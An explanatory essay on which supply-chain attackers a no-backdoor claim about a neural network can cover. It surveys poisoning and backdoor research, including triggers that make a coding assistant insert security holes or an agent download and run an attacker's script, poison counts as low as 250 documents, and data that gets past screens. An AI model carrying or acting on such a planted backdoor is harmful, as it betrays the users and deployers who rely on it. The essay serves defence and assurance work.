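# Which attackers a no-backdoor claim about a neural network can cover

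## What does a no-backdoor claim say, and why must it name an attacker?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately planted and that appears only on inputs meeting a condition the planter chose. On all other inputs, the network does the job its owner expects. An input that meets the condition is called a trigger, and the word is also commonly used for the feature that makes the input meet it, such as a phrase or a sticker. The trigger rule is the function inside the network that determines which inputs meet the condition.

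*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the founding example of a backdoor. It describes a detector that labels US road signs about as well as an honestly trained one, except that it usually labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the stop sign has a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on it. The yellow square is the trigger, and the paper writes the trigger rule as a function P(x) that equals 1 when the image x carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. Wherever P(x) = 1, the attacker wants an answer that differs from an honestly trained network's.

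A backdoor in a language model amounts to a learned conditional instruction to do a certain thing on seeing a certain phrase, as Microsoft put it in research on detecting backdoors published in February 2026. The trigger rule can also be much more complex than matching one phrase. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls the rule a "verifier" and lists rules that respond to sentence structure, writing style or statistical patterns spread over many words. Blocking a known trigger does little against a rule that accepts endlessly many others. The rule the model learns can also be looser than the one the attacker intended. Microsoft found that fragments and corrupted versions of a trigger phrase often set off the backdoor, and that in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word that the model handles as a unit) was enough.

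We consider only backdoors that somebody planted, although an accidental fault can produce behaviour that looks the same.

### Why ordinary accuracy tests miss a backdoor

Developers usually judge a network by its accuracy on a validation set, a batch of examples kept out of training. If none of those examples contains the trigger, the backdoor stays inactive during the test and the accuracy looks normal. An attacker therefore has good reason to choose a trigger that is unlikely to appear in the validation set. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a trojan, its near-synonym for a backdoor, in its glossary partly by the trigger being rare in normal operation, since a common trigger would hurt performance and make users suspicious.

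BadNets shows that a backdoor can barely change a network's error on clean images. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the trigger was one bright pixel in the corner of the image, and Gu and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network trained without the backdoor. On images with the pixel, the networks gave the attacker's chosen answer at least 99.91% of the time.

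Backdoors also had little effect on the road-sign detectors' accuracy on clean images. The detector without a backdoor averaged 90.0%, and three backdoored ones, each triggered by a different sticker, averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. All three mislabelled more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

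One of the three backdoored detectors did lose accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs. Its trigger was a picture of a bomb, and it scored 76.3% on those signs, against 88.3% for the clean detector. A buyer who compared the two class by class would have noticed. But a buyer who has paid someone else to do the training generally has no clean detector to compare with, and networks without backdoors are commonly weak on one class too.

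Testing a model on more ordinary prompts does not rule out a backdoor. Suppose a company runs 100,000 such prompts and sees no misbehaviour. By the usual rule of thumb, three divided by the number of trials, it can say with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 3 in 100,000 prompts of that kind. This bound does not cover the attacker's prompts, which will be of a different kind.

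### A negative about every input

A claim that a model has no backdoor must rule out every possible trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) considers the simple case of receiving a fine-tuned model that is suspected of having a secret trigger phrase. The models in its experiments have vocabularies of up to 151,665 tokens. Even its main test model, with 49,152 tokens, has about 119 trillion possible three-token phrases. Testing a million phrases a second, each in only one prompt, would take nearly four years and would still miss every four-token phrase and every stylistic trigger.

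Enumeration is the crudest method. The same paper describes a better one, which reads one of the trigger's tokens directly from the weights without running the model. The paper also reports that an attacker who knows about the statistic this method uses can suppress it during training without weakening the backdoor. A clean reading is therefore some evidence that the model has no backdoor from an attacker who did not know the test, but very little evidence if the attacker did.

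The difficulty has an exact form. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, writes the question "is this network backdoored?" for an image classifier as

∃ τ ∀ x ∈ A : the network assigns x, with τ written over it, to class j.

A backdoor exists if there is some patch τ such that every input x in the set A lands in the attacker's target class j once the patch covers part of it. The no-backdoor claim is the negation, that every patch fails on at least one input in A. Certifying robustness, the more familiar task of showing that small changes to an input don't change the answer, needs only a single "for all". Wurm proves that, for networks with common ReLU units and patches drawn from a finite set of values, the two-quantifier backdoor question is one level higher than robustness in the standard hierarchy of computational difficulty. Unless that hierarchy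 collapses, no procedure that makes a polynomial number of calls to a robustness checker can settle the question in general. This is a worst-case result, and a particular network may be much easier to check.

Wurm's formula requires someone to specify facts about the attacker before the search starts: which part of the image the patch covers, which values it may take and which class the attacker wants. The formula also requires the patch to work on every input in A. The yellow square in the BadNets detector succeeded on only 90.3% of stop signs, so the detector would not count as backdoored on account of it. The same weights could count as backdoored under a different description of what the attacker wanted.

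A no-backdoor claim must name an attacker because a backdoor is something a person put in the model, which makes the claim partly about the model's history. If the claim were only that no patch, phrase or prompt makes the model misbehave, models nobody had tampered with would fail it too. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) describe universal adversarial patches, which are patterns computed after training that fool a network on a wide range of images. They call these "ghost" backdoors because nobody tampered with the network. For language models, Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical finding that as long as a model has any probability of an undesired behaviour, some prompt will bring it out.

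Inspecting the training data instead of the model does not avoid this problem. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that without some prior knowledge of how the data is structured, planted examples are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features. If every photograph of one class carries the same watermark, nobody can tell from the images alone whether a saboteur or a stock-photo agency put it there. The paper also found that existing defences work by making assumptions, which often go unstated.

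### Claim, evidence and assumption

Engineers who certify railways and aircraft have long had to argue for negative claims like this one, and they have a vocabulary for it. ASEMS's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, written for the UK Ministry of Defence, describes an assurance argument as an explanation of how the available evidence can be interpreted to show that a top-level claim holds. Goal Structuring Notation is a way of drawing such arguments as diagrams, and its reference text is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021). Three of the notation's elements are enough for an argument about backdoors.

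The claim is what the argument is meant to establish. Evidence is what somebody measured, inspected or recorded to support the claim. Adelard, which makes software for drawing these diagrams, gives a hardware reliability report as an example. An assumption is something the argument relies on but does not support. Astah's *Model Elements in GSN*, a manual for another such tool, defines it as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Adelard adds that an explicit assumption can mark a point of uncertainty or something another party is supposed to settle. An assumption may be reasonable, but writing it down lets readers know that it has not been tested as part of the argument.

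The evidence for a no-backdoor claim comes in two kinds. Detection evidence is the result of examining the data or the finished model for signs of a backdoor. Provenance evidence consists of records and checks that show where the data and weights came from and who could have altered them. A finite search can support a claim about all inputs only when combined with a premise about which backdoors could be present. That premise describes an attacker by what they could change and what they knew. The evidence can bear on the backdoors that this attacker could have planted. Any other attacker must be addressed with further evidence or excluded by an explicit assumption that they were absent.

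Two theoretical results show how much a no-backdoor claim depends on the attacker it describes, because they would contradict each other if "backdoor" meant the same thing whoever planted it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) considers an attacker who replaces the training algorithm. It calls a backdoor white-box undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even given the model's full description, including its weights. Such backdoors exist under standard cryptographic assumptions, and no practical scan of the weights gives evidence about whether one is present. Kaneko considers an attacker whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. Training the backdoor into the model is then a way of learning the rule from labelled examples, so a defender who can inspect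 the weights and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process and recover the rule. The result is far from a working scanner, because Kaneko leaves open how the defender would get examples of the trigger and notes that reconstructing a rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. Still, cryptographic secrecy is available only to the attacker who runs the training, not to one who can only supply labels.

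### The two attackers in BadNets

Researchers have linked backdoors to places in the supply chain since the field began. Gu and colleagues described two situations in which a user could receive a backdoored network in their 2017 paper, whose full title ends with "Machine Learning Model Supply Chain".

In the outsourced-training attack, a user fixes the network's design and pays a trainer to find the weights. The user does not fully trust the trainer and accepts the network only if it reaches a target accuracy on a private validation set. Within those limits, a malicious trainer may do anything, including adding training examples, changing the learning rate, or writing the weights by hand. The attacker would ideally add a small separate network to recognise the trigger, but the design is fixed, so the attacker has to build the recogniser into the weights of the network the user asked for.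 In the sign detector, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that pick out visual features) that became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

In the transfer-learning attack, the user downloads a trained model from an online repository and retrains part of it for a new task. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector of US signs and retrained it on clean Swedish signs, keeping the convolutional layers and replacing the later ones, a common shortcut at the time. The Swedish network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network retrained from a clean US model. When the sticker was present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. The neurons that recognised the sticker were in the layers the user had kept, so the backdoor still had an effect even though the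 user had trained only on clean data. That effect was much weaker than in the original detector, and it lowered accuracy generally instead of switching the output to one chosen answer.

Model repositories at the time would not have stopped this. At the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained image models, Gu and colleagues found 22 linked model pages with no checksum, a short code that lets a user verify that a file is the one the publisher posted. One well-liked model had a checksum that did not match its download, and none of its 24 comments mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues guessed that an innocent update had caused it.

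Later taxonomies group attackers differently. Gao and colleagues treat data collection as a separate attack surface, but their "pretrained" category includes both the attacker who trains a backdoored model from scratch and the one who downloads a popular clean model, tampers with it and republishes it. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by capability, separating control over training data from control over the model, so these two attackers again fall into the same group. A checker has reason to distinguish them, because the clean model that the second attacker tampered with may still be available for comparison.

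### A coding assistant with four suppliers

Suppose a company deploys an assistant that writes code for its engineers. The assistant is built on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, released by a publisher, P. The company uses a version that someone else, F, adapted for programming and posted on a model hub. The company then does a final round of fine-tuning in-house, on data partly bought from a vendor, C. In a variant of the case, the company instead outsources all of the training to a contractor, T.

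Each of the four stands in a different attacker position, that is, a place in the supply chain from which someone can influence the model:

- C is a data contributor, who can add or alter training examples but does not run the training.
- F is a checkpoint fine-tuner, who modifies a published model and passes on the result.
- P is a base-model supplier, who trained the pretrained model that others then adapt.
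- T is a training controller, who runs all of the training and delivers the final weights.

A backdoor here might make the assistant insert a security hole when a project's files contain a particular comment, and write sound code in every other project. The assistant would pass the company's coding tests whichever of the four had planted the backdoor. The company also can't read through the weights as it might read open-source software. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit a model that way.

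Suppose the company screens the data it bought from C and finds nothing wrong. This is detection evidence about C, but not about P or F, because a backdoor from either would have been in the weights before C's data arrived. If the company announces, based on this screen, that its assistant has no backdoor, it has assumed without saying so that P and F are honest.

The four positions don't cover every possibility. Gao and colleagues also list poisoned software libraries, joint training by many parties, and tampering after deployment. A compromised library could corrupt the company's in-house fine-tuning even if P, F and C are all honest.

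## What can each attacker change, and what can the checker still see?

Any of C, F, P and T could give the coding assistant the same backdoor, but they would have different means of planting it, and the company would have different material for finding it. An attacker might control the training examples, their labels, the training objective (the score that training is meant to improve), the random numbers used in training, the weights, or the architecture (the layout of the network's layers and connections). The checker might have the training data, the training logs, a reference model (a copy believed clean, from before the suspected tampering), or only the final weights.

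| Position | Examples | Labels | Objective | Randomness | Weights | Architecture | What the checker usually holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data contributor (C) | Some | Sometimes | No | No | No | No | The data, the training logs, and the model before and after training |
| Checkpoint fine-tuner (F) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a change shows against the original | F's weights, and the original model as a reference |
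| Base-model supplier (P) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until others train further | Yes | The base weights, with data and logs from later training only |
| Training controller (T) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to delivery | Yes, unless the buyer fixed it | The final weights, and sometimes the data the buyer sent |

A data contributor has the fewest powers. *SCR* (2026), which proposes a way to find poisoned images in a training set, assumes this kind of attacker. The attacker can alter some of the images they contribute, and sometimes the labels, but cannot influence the model or the training procedure. Controlling the labels is a separate power because a third party may do the labelling. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures supply the labels.

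The company can see almost everything C did. The defender in *SCR* has all of the training data, chooses the architecture, runs the training and holds a small set of labelled examples known to be clean. The defender doesn't know whether anyone poisoned the data, how much of it they altered, or what the trigger is. The clean examples are a separate assumption, since somebody has to vouch for them. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, makes the same assumption in every threat model. The company could meet this assumption by having its own engineers write some examples.

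An attacker can contribute poisoned data without being a contracted vendor. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of backdoors in AI agents, distinguishes an attacker who supplies recordings of an agent at work from one who cannot touch the recordings but tampers with the environment in which the developer makes them. In the second case, the developer produces the poisoned examples itself, so no outside supplier appears in its purchase records.

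F can do anything to its copy of the model before passing it on. Gao and colleagues describe an early attack of this kind, in which the attacker had a published model but none of its training data. The attacker worked backwards from the model to synthesise substitute data, then retrained part of the network. F cannot change P's original, which the company can download and compare with F's copy.

The checker can't make such a comparison for P, because any earlier version of the model would also have come from P. The company has full records of its own fine-tuning, but those are evidence about C, not P.

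T leaves the checker with the least evidence, even when the victim starts with a clean dataset. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes such a case of outsourced training. Screening the dataset would not show whether the network has a backdoor, because the contractor can train on other data as well. If the victim also leaves the network's design to the contractor, the contractor can build the backdoor into the architecture, a type of attack that Vassilev and colleagues associate with outsourced training. Gao and colleagues add that people outsource because they lack computing power or expertise, which rules out some tests. For example, one well-known method of searching for triggers requires the checker to train its own reference models.

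Control over randomness is the least obvious of the six powers. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. An attacker who manipulates which parts are switched off can lower the model's accuracy on chosen classes. This is sabotage rather than a backdoor, but it shows that an attacker can steer a model without altering the data.

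### Position and installation channel

An installation channel is a route by which the trigger rule can enter the model, such as the labels, the choice of inputs, the training randomness, direct edits to the weights, or the architecture. An attacker's position determines which of these channels they can use. All four attackers can poison data, but C can do only that.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) sorts earlier attacks by how much control the attacker needs. Attackers who poison data influence the model only indirectly, and recent work shows that this poisoning can leave separable signatures in the model's internal representations. Attackers with access to the weights or the training procedure can add a malicious term to the training objective or set parameters directly.

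An attacker can also change both the training data and the training objective. *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who downloads MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and clinical text, tampers with it and uploads the result. The attacker mismatches some images and texts, and adds a term to the training objective that pushes the model's representations of poisoned images away from those of clean ones. With both changes, the attacker needed to mismatch only 0.05% of the data for the backdoor to work 99% of the time. Testing a detector only against mislabelled data would leave out the change to the training objective.

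Suppose a detector has caught every backdoored checkpoint in an experiment, and the experimenters made all of those checkpoints by fine-tuning on poisoned data. The result covers F only if F also fine-tuned on poisoned data, and F did not have to. For the same reason, Kaneko's theorem about trigger rules that arrive through labels does not cover F. A claim about an attacker position has to cover the strongest channel open to someone in that position, regardless of which channel the experiments used.

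"Strongest" here means hardest to detect, and the channel that is hardest to detect may not have the highest success rate. Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, attacked image models at three points. They poisoned the pretraining images, tampered with a released model, and poisoned the labelled data for the final task. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the backdoor succeeded on 99.62% of images that carried the trigger when they poisoned the final task's data, 98.89% when they poisoned the pretraining images, and 96.48% when they tampered with the released model.

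The tampered release was the least successful of these attacks, but none of the three detectors that Shen and colleagues tried caught it. Its attacker had adjusted the model's parameters directly and put nothing in the victim's training data. The detectors that examine models and inputs caught the backdoors that came from the final task's data, and the one that examines datasets did well at picking out poisoned pretraining images. These results show that detectors can do well against poisoned data and still miss edited weights entirely. They don't show that such tampering is undetectable today, because the experiment used two image architectures and detectors from 2022 or earlier.

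### When evidence about one attacker covers another

Evidence gathered against one attacker sometimes covers a second one, under two conditions. The second attacker must have no powers that the first lacked, and the checker must have at least as much access as before. Write K(A) for everything attacker A can change or know, and V(A) for everything the checker can see when A is the suspect. Evidence that rules out every backdoor A could have planted also rules out B's if

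K(B) ⊆ K(A) and V(A) ⊆ V(B).

The first condition ensures that A could have planted any backdoor that B could plant. The second ensures that the checker can repeat the same examination. K should include what the attacker knows, because an attacker who knows the test may be able to train a backdoor that passes it.

This case meets both conditions. Suppose the company has a test that compares a model before and after fine-tuning, and somebody has established that it finds any backdoor added by a person with full control of the fine-tuning. The company acquired the test to check F, but can also use it to check C, whose data went into the company's own final round of fine-tuning. C could alter some examples and perhaps their labels, which F could also have done. The company has the weights from before and after its own training run, just as it has P's original and F's version, and it also has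 C's data. The premise about the test is demanding, but if the test finds any backdoor F could add, it also finds any that C could add. The earlier copy must predate the use of C's data, but it can contain other backdoors.

The company screened C's data and found nothing suspicious, but this result fails both conditions for counting as evidence about P. Unlike C, P could set the objective and write the weights by hand, and the company has none of P's training data to screen.

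Even if T only slips some poisoned examples into the training set, as C might have done, the company cannot screen them, because T never hands them over. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), which proposes a way to remove unknown backdoors from language models, distinguishes the setting where the defender controls the training and has the data from the setting where the defender receives a finished model from an attacker who had that control and data. Gao and colleagues conclude that inspecting data before deployment is feasible only against attackers who poison data that the victim collects.

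The rule also requires evidence against everything the first attacker could have done, and experiments rarely provide that. A detector that catches 95% of a varied set of backdoors may do far worse against a weaker attacker if the backdoors that attacker can plant are among the 5% it misses. Clean-label attackers, for example, can alter training examples but not their labels, so they are strictly weaker than attackers who can alter both. Yet Vassilev and colleagues report that two well-known data screens, spectral signatures and activation clustering, were ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers, although methods of this type had worked on image networks. The change from images to malware may explain part of that failure.

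### Poisoning that an honest supplier passes on

An honest base-model supplier can still deliver a backdoored model if somebody poisoned the training data. Jin and colleagues consider this the only way to backdoor a large model during pretraining, because they think well-known companies are unlikely to let anyone compromise the training itself. They also expect poisoning the data to be difficult, because those companies collect so much of it from so many sources.

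Vassilev and colleagues are less reassured by the volume of data. They cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters might need 11 trillion tokens of training text, and they regard the range of sources this requires as a large opening for attackers. For instance, some datasets are published as lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. If the publisher provides a cryptographic hash of each item, downloaders can detect replaced content, but not content that was already malicious when the publisher first listed it.

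Shen and colleagues tested a version of this attack, in which a developer scrapes altered images from the internet and pretrains on them. An existing method raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 by only 2.83 percentage points over the baseline. They suggest that the pretraining itself interfered with the attack, since one of the models they used hides 75% of each image, often including the trigger, and learns by filling in the hidden part. A method adapted to this masking produced the 98.89% success rate. But they pretrained on only 20 classes of images, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many poisoned pages an attacker would need in a web-scale dataset.

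The people who poison P's data can do only what a data contributor can, but the company can't observe them any better than it can observe P. By the carry-over rule, evidence that covered a malicious P would also cover them. Screening C's data and finding nothing would not cover them, because the company never sees the data they contributed to.

Because poisoning can be inherited, assuming that P is honest does not exclude the people who contributed to P's data. Assuming that P's weights contained no backdoor when the company received them would exclude those contributors, but that is much harder to support. The same distinction applies to F, who may have fine-tuned in good faith on a poisoned dataset.

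### Backdoors that must survive later training

P and T have nearly the same powers, but others continue training P's model after P hands it over. P's backdoor therefore has to survive whatever F and the company do next, while T's only has to work in the model that T delivers.

Gao and colleagues rate attack success as "very high" for outsourced training and "medium" for pretrained models. They note that the pretrained-model attacker usually needs some knowledge of the later task or its data, and usually has to compute a suitable trigger instead of choosing one freely. Consistent with this, Shen and colleagues report success rates from 66.34% to 99.18% for their tampered models, and attribute the spread to the attacker not knowing what the victim would do with the model. But later training does not always remove a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors in pretrained models that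 persisted after users fine-tuned the models, and others that persisted through additional safety training.

P's backdoor has to survive further training, which narrows P's options. T could use a fragile backdoor, such as one that depends on the exact values of certain weights and that a little more training would destroy. A test designed to find durable backdoors might therefore work well against P but miss T's backdoor.

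The same publisher can be a training controller for one customer and a base-model supplier for another. If a company downloads publisher P's model and runs it unchanged, P is its training controller, because P ran all of the training and delivered the final weights. If a second company fine-tunes the same model extensively, P is its base-model supplier. The two companies would need different evidence for the same no-backdoor claim.

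### How published lists divide up attackers

Gao and colleagues list six attack surfaces. Data collection corresponds to the data contributor, outsourcing corresponds to the training controller, and "pretrained" corresponds to P and F together. The other three, code poisoning, collaborative learning and post-deployment, are outside the four positions.

The current NIST taxonomy, from March 2025, lists capabilities instead. For predictive systems such as image classifiers, Vassilev and colleagues list control of training data, the model, test inputs and source code, and the ability to query the model. They also include a limit on control of the labels. Source code includes random number generators and third-party libraries. Their shorter list for generative models has no entry for source code, although they discuss software dependencies elsewhere. Such lists help to work out what a given attacker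 controls, but they don't identify the attacker, because even T comes under "model control", along with P and F.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that a backdoor attacker must control test inputs as well as training data, because the trigger has to be in the input when the model runs. In the coding assistant's case, whoever planted the backdoor would need a way to get the special comment into a project's files.

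Other schemes are less suited to a no-backdoor claim. *SoK* arranges threat models on a spectrum from white-box access, where attacker and defender both see everything, to black-box access, where both see very little. Outsourced training fits this spectrum poorly because the attacker sees everything and the defender sees only the weights. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by direction, such as data to model or model to data. Its data-to-model category groups poisoning with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a finished model to ignore its restrictions and require no role in the supply chain.

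### Attackers outside the four positions

Some attackers outside the four positions still change the weights. In the code-poisoning attack that Gao and colleagues describe, the attacker corrupts the shared library code that computes the training objective, without ever seeing the victim's data or model. The corrupted code generates its own trigger examples during training, so the victim's dataset stays clean and would pass any screen. The code is also difficult to audit because it may run to tens of thousands of lines. In collaborative learning, many participants train a shared model on private data that the server combining their work is not allowed to inspect.

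Other attackers leave the published weights alone and interfere with the running system. Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing 84 of an image classifier's 88 million weight bits created a backdoor. The experimenters intended the changes to be made through rowhammer, a hardware fault that lets one program disturb another program's memory on the same machine, but they did not carry out that step. Such an attack would change the weights in memory after the company had inspected the file.

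*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) attacks Stable Diffusion without changing its weights, so the model file stays bit-for-bit identical to the official release. Stable Diffusion makes images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. In the sampler's deterministic mode, the starting noise and the prompt together determine the finished image. The attacker replaces the function that supplies the noise, for example through a malicious software package, so that it returns noise chosen in advance. When the user typed the prompt the attacker had prepared for, the system produced the attacker's image exactly, in all 100 trials and on three versions of the model. With other prompts, the images were only somewhat closer to the attacker's than chance would predict.

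No method that examines only the model, its inputs or its outputs can detect this attack, which You et al. call "inherently undetectable". But the altered function is ordinary tampered software, so somebody could find it by comparing the installed packages with the official ones. You et al. propose a defence that uses a hardware source of quantum randomness to pass fresh noise directly to the image generator, bypassing the corrupted function. An attacker who could rewrite more of the inference code could presumably stop the generator from using that noise.

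A no-backdoor claim must therefore specify the artefact it describes. If the artefact is a particular file of weights, identified by its hash, the claim must cover or exclude everyone who could have influenced the file before somebody computed the hash, including the four suppliers, the people who contributed to their data and the developers of the training software. Such a claim can be true even if the deployed system has a *DiffusionHijack*-style backdoor. If the artefact is the coding assistant that people use, the claim must also address the inference software and the machines it runs on. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on hosting platforms to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, which is sensible for their report. But a buyer who takes a claim about the file as a claim about the assistant is assuming that nobody tampered with the rest of the system.

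## Can a claim cover people who contribute training data?

C, the data vendor in the coding-assistant example, has fewer powers than the other three suppliers, and the company can read everything C sent. If a no-backdoor claim can cover any attacker, it should cover C. Whether it can depends partly on how many poisoned examples a backdoor needs. For example, if screening misses twenty poisoned examples, they won't create a backdoor if more than twenty are needed.

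### How few examples are enough

Researchers used to express how much text an attacker controls as a share of the training data. Earlier work on pretraining, for instance, assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the text. Under that assumption, larger models look safer because they train on more text, and 0.1% of it soon becomes more than anyone could plausibly plant.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger training sets require more poisoned documents. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, each pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but did not work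 with 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more poison. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. Text was already noticeably degraded at an increase of 50, and the trigger caused increases of more than 200.

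Gibberish is easy to measure, but few attackers would want it. Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. Success again tracked the number of poisoned examples, even though their share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%. A third experiment tested fine-tuning, the stage at which C's data enters. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface.

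The experiments left open whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. It might not, since further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that made the model switch to German.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this question with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, some of it poisoned. They then post-trained each model on clean data to make it an agent that could issue commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from an address the attacker controlled. One trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would appear on that company's machines without the attacker's help.

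With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest agent issued the malicious command on 92.7% of prompts with such a path. A prompt counted as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. Hu and colleagues argue that this measure is appropriate because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The clean post-training barely changed the rate, which was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. On ordinary command-line prompts the agents never issued the command, and they did about as well on capability tests as agents without the backdoor.

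The attack's success rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Three small sizes are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger, but the trend gives no reason to expect larger models to be safer.

This experiment poisoned 0.1% of the corpus, which comes to about 500,000 of the researchers' short documents, far more than 250. When they used a rare string of symbols as the trigger instead of a file path, the attack succeeded 20.0% of the time at this full dose and 1.4% of the time with 2,500 documents. Each figure comes from a single training run. The near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found therefore holds for simple behaviours measured soon after the model learns them. A backdoor that has to survive post-training and produce a working command may need many more documents, and nobody has established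 how many.

### Stating the limit as a count

Suppose a publisher claims that its model has no backdoor from anyone who supplied less than 0.001% of the training text. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens. For their 600-million-parameter model, trained on about 12 billion tokens, 0.001% is about 71 such documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor. For their 13-billion-parameter model, it is about 1,550, six times the number that succeeded, so the same claim would cover an attacker who could create a backdoor.

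In general, an attacker with a share p of a corpus of T tokens can place

n = pT / L

documents of L tokens each, and n grows with the corpus while p stays fixed. A claim that covers small contributors should therefore give a count: no backdoor from anyone who supplied fewer than n documents. The count has to include everything one person controls, since someone can open many accounts or buy several websites.

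A limit on the number of poisoned examples does not suit every attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned data that shifts a model's opinions, and found that the poisoned share of the dataset mattered. 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had as strong an effect as 4,000 among 10,000. A claim meant to cover both this attack and trigger phrases needs a limit on the share as well as the number.

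A developer could measure such a limit for its own training pipeline with an older method. In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) proposed finding the smallest amount of poisoned data from which a pipeline learns a backdoor. They assume that the attacker contributes data, and they exclude attacks on the supply chain and the training infrastructure. They reason that the resources such an attacker needs grow roughly with the amount of data to be compromised, because platforms moderate what users post and collectors can set a quota for each contributor.

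The developer cannot know which backdoor an attacker will choose, so the audit uses one that should be easier to learn than any realistic choice. For images, this is an artificial pattern that covers 5% of the picture and is paired with a common label. The developer trains the model repeatedly with increasing amounts of this poison and plots how often the pattern produces the label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define the "resistance point" as the point where the curve stops steepening. In practice, they put it about halfway between the curve's lowest and highest values. For a classifier trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the resistance point was 0.006% of the data, or three images.

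This artificial backdoor should be the easiest one that an attacker would have reason to plant. A larger pattern would be easier still, but an attacker who can cover that much of an input can use an adversarial patch and doesn't need to poison the training data. Realistic backdoors use smaller or subtler triggers, which needed more poisoned data in the experiments.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then searched for training settings that raise the resistance point and reported three- to fivefold increases with a slight loss of accuracy. Even a fivefold increase would raise a resistance point of three images to only fifteen.

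The audit is useful support for a claim because it does not require anyone to recognise the poison. It tests how the pipeline responds to a given amount of bad data, whoever supplied it. But the resistance point is too high a limit, because at that dose the backdoor already works about half as well as it ever will. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov count any non-trivial success as a successful attack, since even occasional misbehaviour can do harm in a self-driving car. A cautious developer would set the limit well below the resistance point and convert the percentage into a count. The developer would also have to repeat the audit after changing the training settings, because the method works by showing that those settings matter.

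### What data screens catch

Few vendors will supply so little data that the limit alone covers them. Suppose C sent N examples and may have poisoned every one, and the pipeline needs n poisoned examples to learn a backdoor. A screen that catches a fraction q of them leaves (1 − q)N in the dataset, so it protects the company only if

(1 − q)N < n.

Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack on instruction tuning in which 100 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to work. If C sent 5,000 poisoned examples, the screen would have to catch more than 98% of them to leave fewer than 100. Some screens do that well against some attacks but catch almost none of the poisoned examples from others.

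Draganov and colleagues report the worst results for screens. They had one model answer 52,000 everyday prompts while secretly favouring some target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. They also told it to be brief, which left little room for the preference to show. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or that a second model judged even slightly favourable to it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers. A typical example was a request to convert a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, answered with a two-digit number. Other models trained on this data still picked up the preference, and often named the target when asked about their favourite things.

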